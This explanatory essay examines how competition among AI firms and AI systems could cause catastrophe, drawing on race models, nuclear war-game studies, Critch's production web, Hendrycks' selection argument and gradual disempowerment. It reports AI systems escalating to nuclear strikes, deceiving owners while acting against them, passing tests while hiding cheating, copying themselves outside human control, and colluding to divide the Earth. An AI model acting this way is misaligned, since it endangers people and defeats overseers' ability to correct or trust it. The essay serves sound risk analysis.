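Rivals who can watch each other and adjust have more options than those who choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the firms may race even though restraint would also have been stable.

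Profit alone is a weak motive for restraint. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, both firms gain by keeping to the safe pace only if that yearly risk exceeds the yearly profit growth they give up. If, hypothetically, profits grew by 20% a year in a race and 10% at the safe pace, the firms would prefer to race unless the risk were above 10% a year, while the public would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

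Restraint also becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built. If rivals learn of new capabilities only at release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. An AI inspector, like the one suggested for weapons programmes, could help by reporting only whether a rival was keeping to the agreed speed. That would expose cheating without telling close competitors how close they are, knowledge that makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to catch any cheating and not to leak anything else it saw.

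In 2026, people at AI companies described competitive pressure not to slow down and looked for a way around it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced support.

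The letter and the executives' statements don't oblige any company to slow down. Support for common rules also doesn't show which game the companies are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals bound. Rules that let outsiders see unreleased systems would be especially useful, since hidden progress makes restraint hard to sustain. Governments can also stop a company outright. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. But no government has that kind of power over a foreign rival's laboratories.

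### Language models in nuclear crises

AI Impacts leaves open whether AI agents that respond to attacks would make a nuclear confrontation safer or more dangerous. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Sometimes an accident replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew about the accident.

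Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended crises and lost all of them, but with a deadline it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game and won 75% of them.

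The game's rules explain some of the escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so backing down usually meant losing. The study included only 21 games and no human players under the same rules, so it can't show that AI would handle a crisis worse than people do.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far more restraint. The researchers gave eight language models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. But when the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

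Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the situation probably explains part of why it was much more violent in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent or score, while Payne's players had to beat an opponent. This fits AI Impacts' premise that competition can make a cautious player dangerous, though the studies also differed in their instructions and the options they offered.

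Older experiments also suggest that AI could escalate conflicts. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most language models escalated in war games between invented countries, and that some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The same summary describes a simulated conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. This is a more direct reason to think AI advice could make a crisis worse, but the models are now several generations old.

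Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now language models would influence a crisis mainly through advice. Deterrence could still create pressure to automate. Payne cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because people have less power to call it off. An AI system that can reliably keep a promise of restraint can also reliably carry out a threat, including in response to an accident it has mistaken for an attack.

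## Could the harm reach existential scale?

AI Impacts raises the objection to its own argument that nobody knows of a case where destructive competition led to an existential catastrophe. One reason may be that competitors have always needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this to ideologies. An ideology can do terrible harm to its followers, but one that ruins them runs out of people to spread it, or loses to a rival whose followers are better off. Companies and armies have faced a similar limit, because they need workers, customers and soldiers. AI could remove the limit by doing the work, the buying and the fighting, but that alone doesn't explain how an economy or a war that doesn't need people would come to destroy them.

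### An economy that runs itself

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how market competition could cause extinction. The story begins with software that does a manager's job. Companies that leave decisions to it move faster, so the rest must adopt it or fall behind. Automated firms in construction, utilities, materials and manufacturing start trading with each other, until together they can supply everything they need. They replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages, and people enjoy plenty of cheap goods. Because banks are too slow, the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts can't help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are doing well.

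By the time people are sure that this "production web" is working against them, its facilities are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, to shut down. The firms no longer need customers. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give in. The ending is the same each time, because competitive pressure leads another company or country to take the next step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and concludes that repairing or closing any single AI system might not stop it.

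The story is weakest on what happens to the owners. In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if every firm's AI was working for them. He argued that an AI chief executive that served its board would explain where things were heading and ask for help in preventing an outcome disastrous for every firm. Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AI executives to stop checking in, because waiting for human approval slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to end this practice, but they would fail to reach a deal. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day, while understanding that its actions will kill them, is a central example of misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what the people it works for want.

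Christiano also doubted that ruthless firms would win quickly. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one investor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about a third. Either way, the investor ends up thousands of times richer.

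But keeping people in charge takes time as well as money. A firm that waits a week for decisions its rivals make in seconds could go bankrupt long before the economy grew 10,000-fold. Its owners can safely avoid the delay only if they can trust their AI to act unsupervised. So the production web does seem to require misaligned AI. Competition explains why people would give such systems so much freedom, as another commenter argued.

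That commenter also thought governments would step in, because a few powers control most of the AI industry and already regulate companies over dangers much smaller than extinction. Those powers have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Critch was less confident. His personal estimates, which were not based on a model, were at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

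Critch also describes a "flash war", which doesn't depend on AI with bad goals. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to respond to an attack by annihilating the other side and its allies. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, which sets off a war. It makes little difference whether machines retaliate automatically or people do so on standing instructions. The harm reaches existential scale because both sides have promised total destruction and Critch stipulates that nobody survives, which is a strong assumption about any war.

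*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, covers the two levels of harm in separate claims. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the thinking people do.) One claim is that a lack of coordination between deployed AGIs is a major source of existential risk. The other is that conflict between them could cause suffering on a large scale. A flash war that killed a billion people would support the second claim, but humanity could still recover from it.

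### Natural selection among AI systems

If the production web needs misaligned AI, competition may produce it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that even if some developers build safe systems, less scrupulous systems will outcompete them. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The first is variation, and AI systems will vary because companies and armies adapt them to different jobs. The second is that new versions resemble old ones, which will happen because developers reuse the code, data and designs that worked. The third is that some variants spread faster than others, as popular products do.

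Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it does slightly better, and other companies copy it. The harm becomes permanent when AI systems take over the design of their successors, because people can then no longer correct the behavior that competition has selected for.

A small advantage is enough for unscrupulous AI agents to spread widely. If they start as 1% of all agents, and their numbers grow by 10% more per generation than those of the rest, they make up half the population after about 48 generations. Hendrycks expects that several AI generations could eventually pass within minutes. But Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether unscrupulous agents spread faster or slower than honest ones. If customers and courts punish cheating enough to make unscrupulous agents spread more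 slowly, those agents almost disappear.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. The word covers any behaviour that spreads an AI system at others' expense, with or without intent, so an AI that takes somebody's job may count. It is much easier to show that AI will be selfish in this sense than that it will fight to stay in power.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the most detailed objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dog breeders have made many breeds gentle by preventing aggressive animals from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich point out that this satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions and produces the opposite of selfishness. The conditions cover both deliberate breeding and blind selection in the wild, but Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness follows only from blind selection. For now, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, so selection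 among those systems is like dog breeding.

A domesticated species can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and armies may want AI that is good at killing. Breeders also select only for what they can see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and an AI system that behaves well only during tests would pass them. They answer that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. This is a fair point about the trait's origin, but selection could still spread it. If developers remove only the cheating they detect, undetected cheating that helps a system score well will become more common.

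They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without supervision, and competing for money and computing power, would be a grave danger. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), the newest version of the evolutionary argument, starts from the same distinction, contrasting "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment does the selecting. Evolution could be much faster in AI than in animals, because AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design. Boudry, responding in Quillette (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026), accepts that selection works in software as it does in living things. So both sides fear AI that reproduces outside human control, but they disagree about how likely competition is to produce it.

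### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system rebels or secretly seeks power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

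Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police and army could ignore its citizens almost completely. Culture could also come to depend less on people if AI systems created ideas and passed them on to each other, because a harmful idea would no longer die out with its human followers.

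Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another can backfire. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people depend on the state just when it no longer depends on their taxes.

The paper separates two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but lose their influence, which would be an existential catastrophe under AI Impacts' definition if the loss were drastic and lasting. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to survive because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because supply chains for human necessities break down. Absolute disempowerment is harder to believe. One critic of the paper estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output today, and, as in Hanson's model, the share needed would shrink as the economy grew. A person who cared could easily afford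 to keep everyone alive, provided they still controlled the money.

Critics think some people would remain in control. If AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders can keep their profits and politicians their offices simply by guarding their own power. The likely result, they expect, is a few people with enormous power. One of the paper's co-authors replied that many chief executives already don't understand most of what goes on in their companies, and that one who stops a harmful practice can't stop competitors from continuing it.

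A defender of the paper's argument imagined two teams, each with its own AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to survive, but with its people no longer in charge. A critic answered that if Team B's AI is reliably loyal, it can pursue power just as hard as Team A's and still defer to people about how to use that power, so the condition puts Team B at very little disadvantage.

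Meeting the condition slows a developer down only if loyal AI takes extra work to build. In the critic's example, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends one month on safety work, which succeeds half the time. B then finishes first in a third of cases, and finishes first and keeps control of its AI in only a sixth. This result is frightening, but it comes from misaligned AI and a safety race, neither of which is needed for the danger that Kulveit and colleagues set out to describe.

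Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, from sociology. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each change makes the next one worse, and no opposing force is strong enough to reverse it. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI well before it has displaced them, because they respond to what they think is coming. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their wealth to sway politics and public opinion, and automated police to stop protests before they grow. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while governments still need people to work and to obey. If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to lose power gradually and without conflict, but the social conflict he predicts could also end badly.

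Of these scenarios, gradual disempowerment is most plausibly a danger separate from misalignment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a "Phase 2" problem, which people face after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. But if AI stays loyal to its owners, a small group will probably rule. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on whether influence held by only a handful of people counts as humanity having influence over its future.

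### One dominant power or enforced agreements

Destructive competition can end if one competitor wins. Hendrycks imagines a company, OpenMind, that builds human-level AI first and sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals. Its researchers are trustworthy and never abuse their position, so nearly all AI is safe. He considers this scenario far too optimistic, and the same doubt applies to Alexander's guardian AI.

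Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives another reason to distrust a single winner, because a ruler with an automated army and economy wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. Becoming that ruler would probably also involve a safety race, with permanent control of the world as the prize.

Agreements could ban particular dangerous activities without eliminating the rivals. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central human control. A group of countries could set up a joint inspectorate for this, rather than a world government, with authority only over the copying of AI systems. AI could do much of the monitoring.

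Critch wants researchers to start working now on methods of bargaining between AI systems and their owners. Commenters on his post expected loyal AI systems to work out such methods themselves. One added that an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same.

Cooperation between AI systems could also harm people. In a faster version of the production web, Critch imagines three automated organisations that avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth between them. Each covers its own sector with factories, and people die out. Better bargaining between machines would make such collusion easier. An agreement enforced by AI protects people only if they, or AI systems loyal to them, help make it and can punish those who break it.

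The number of parties also matters. As long as a few governments have authority over nearly all the companies that can build the most powerful AI, they have a manageable number of places to inspect. If small firms and poor countries could build equally dangerous systems, inspectors would need access to computers everywhere and the force to shut them down. Inspectors with those powers would be hard to distinguish from the single dominant power that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.
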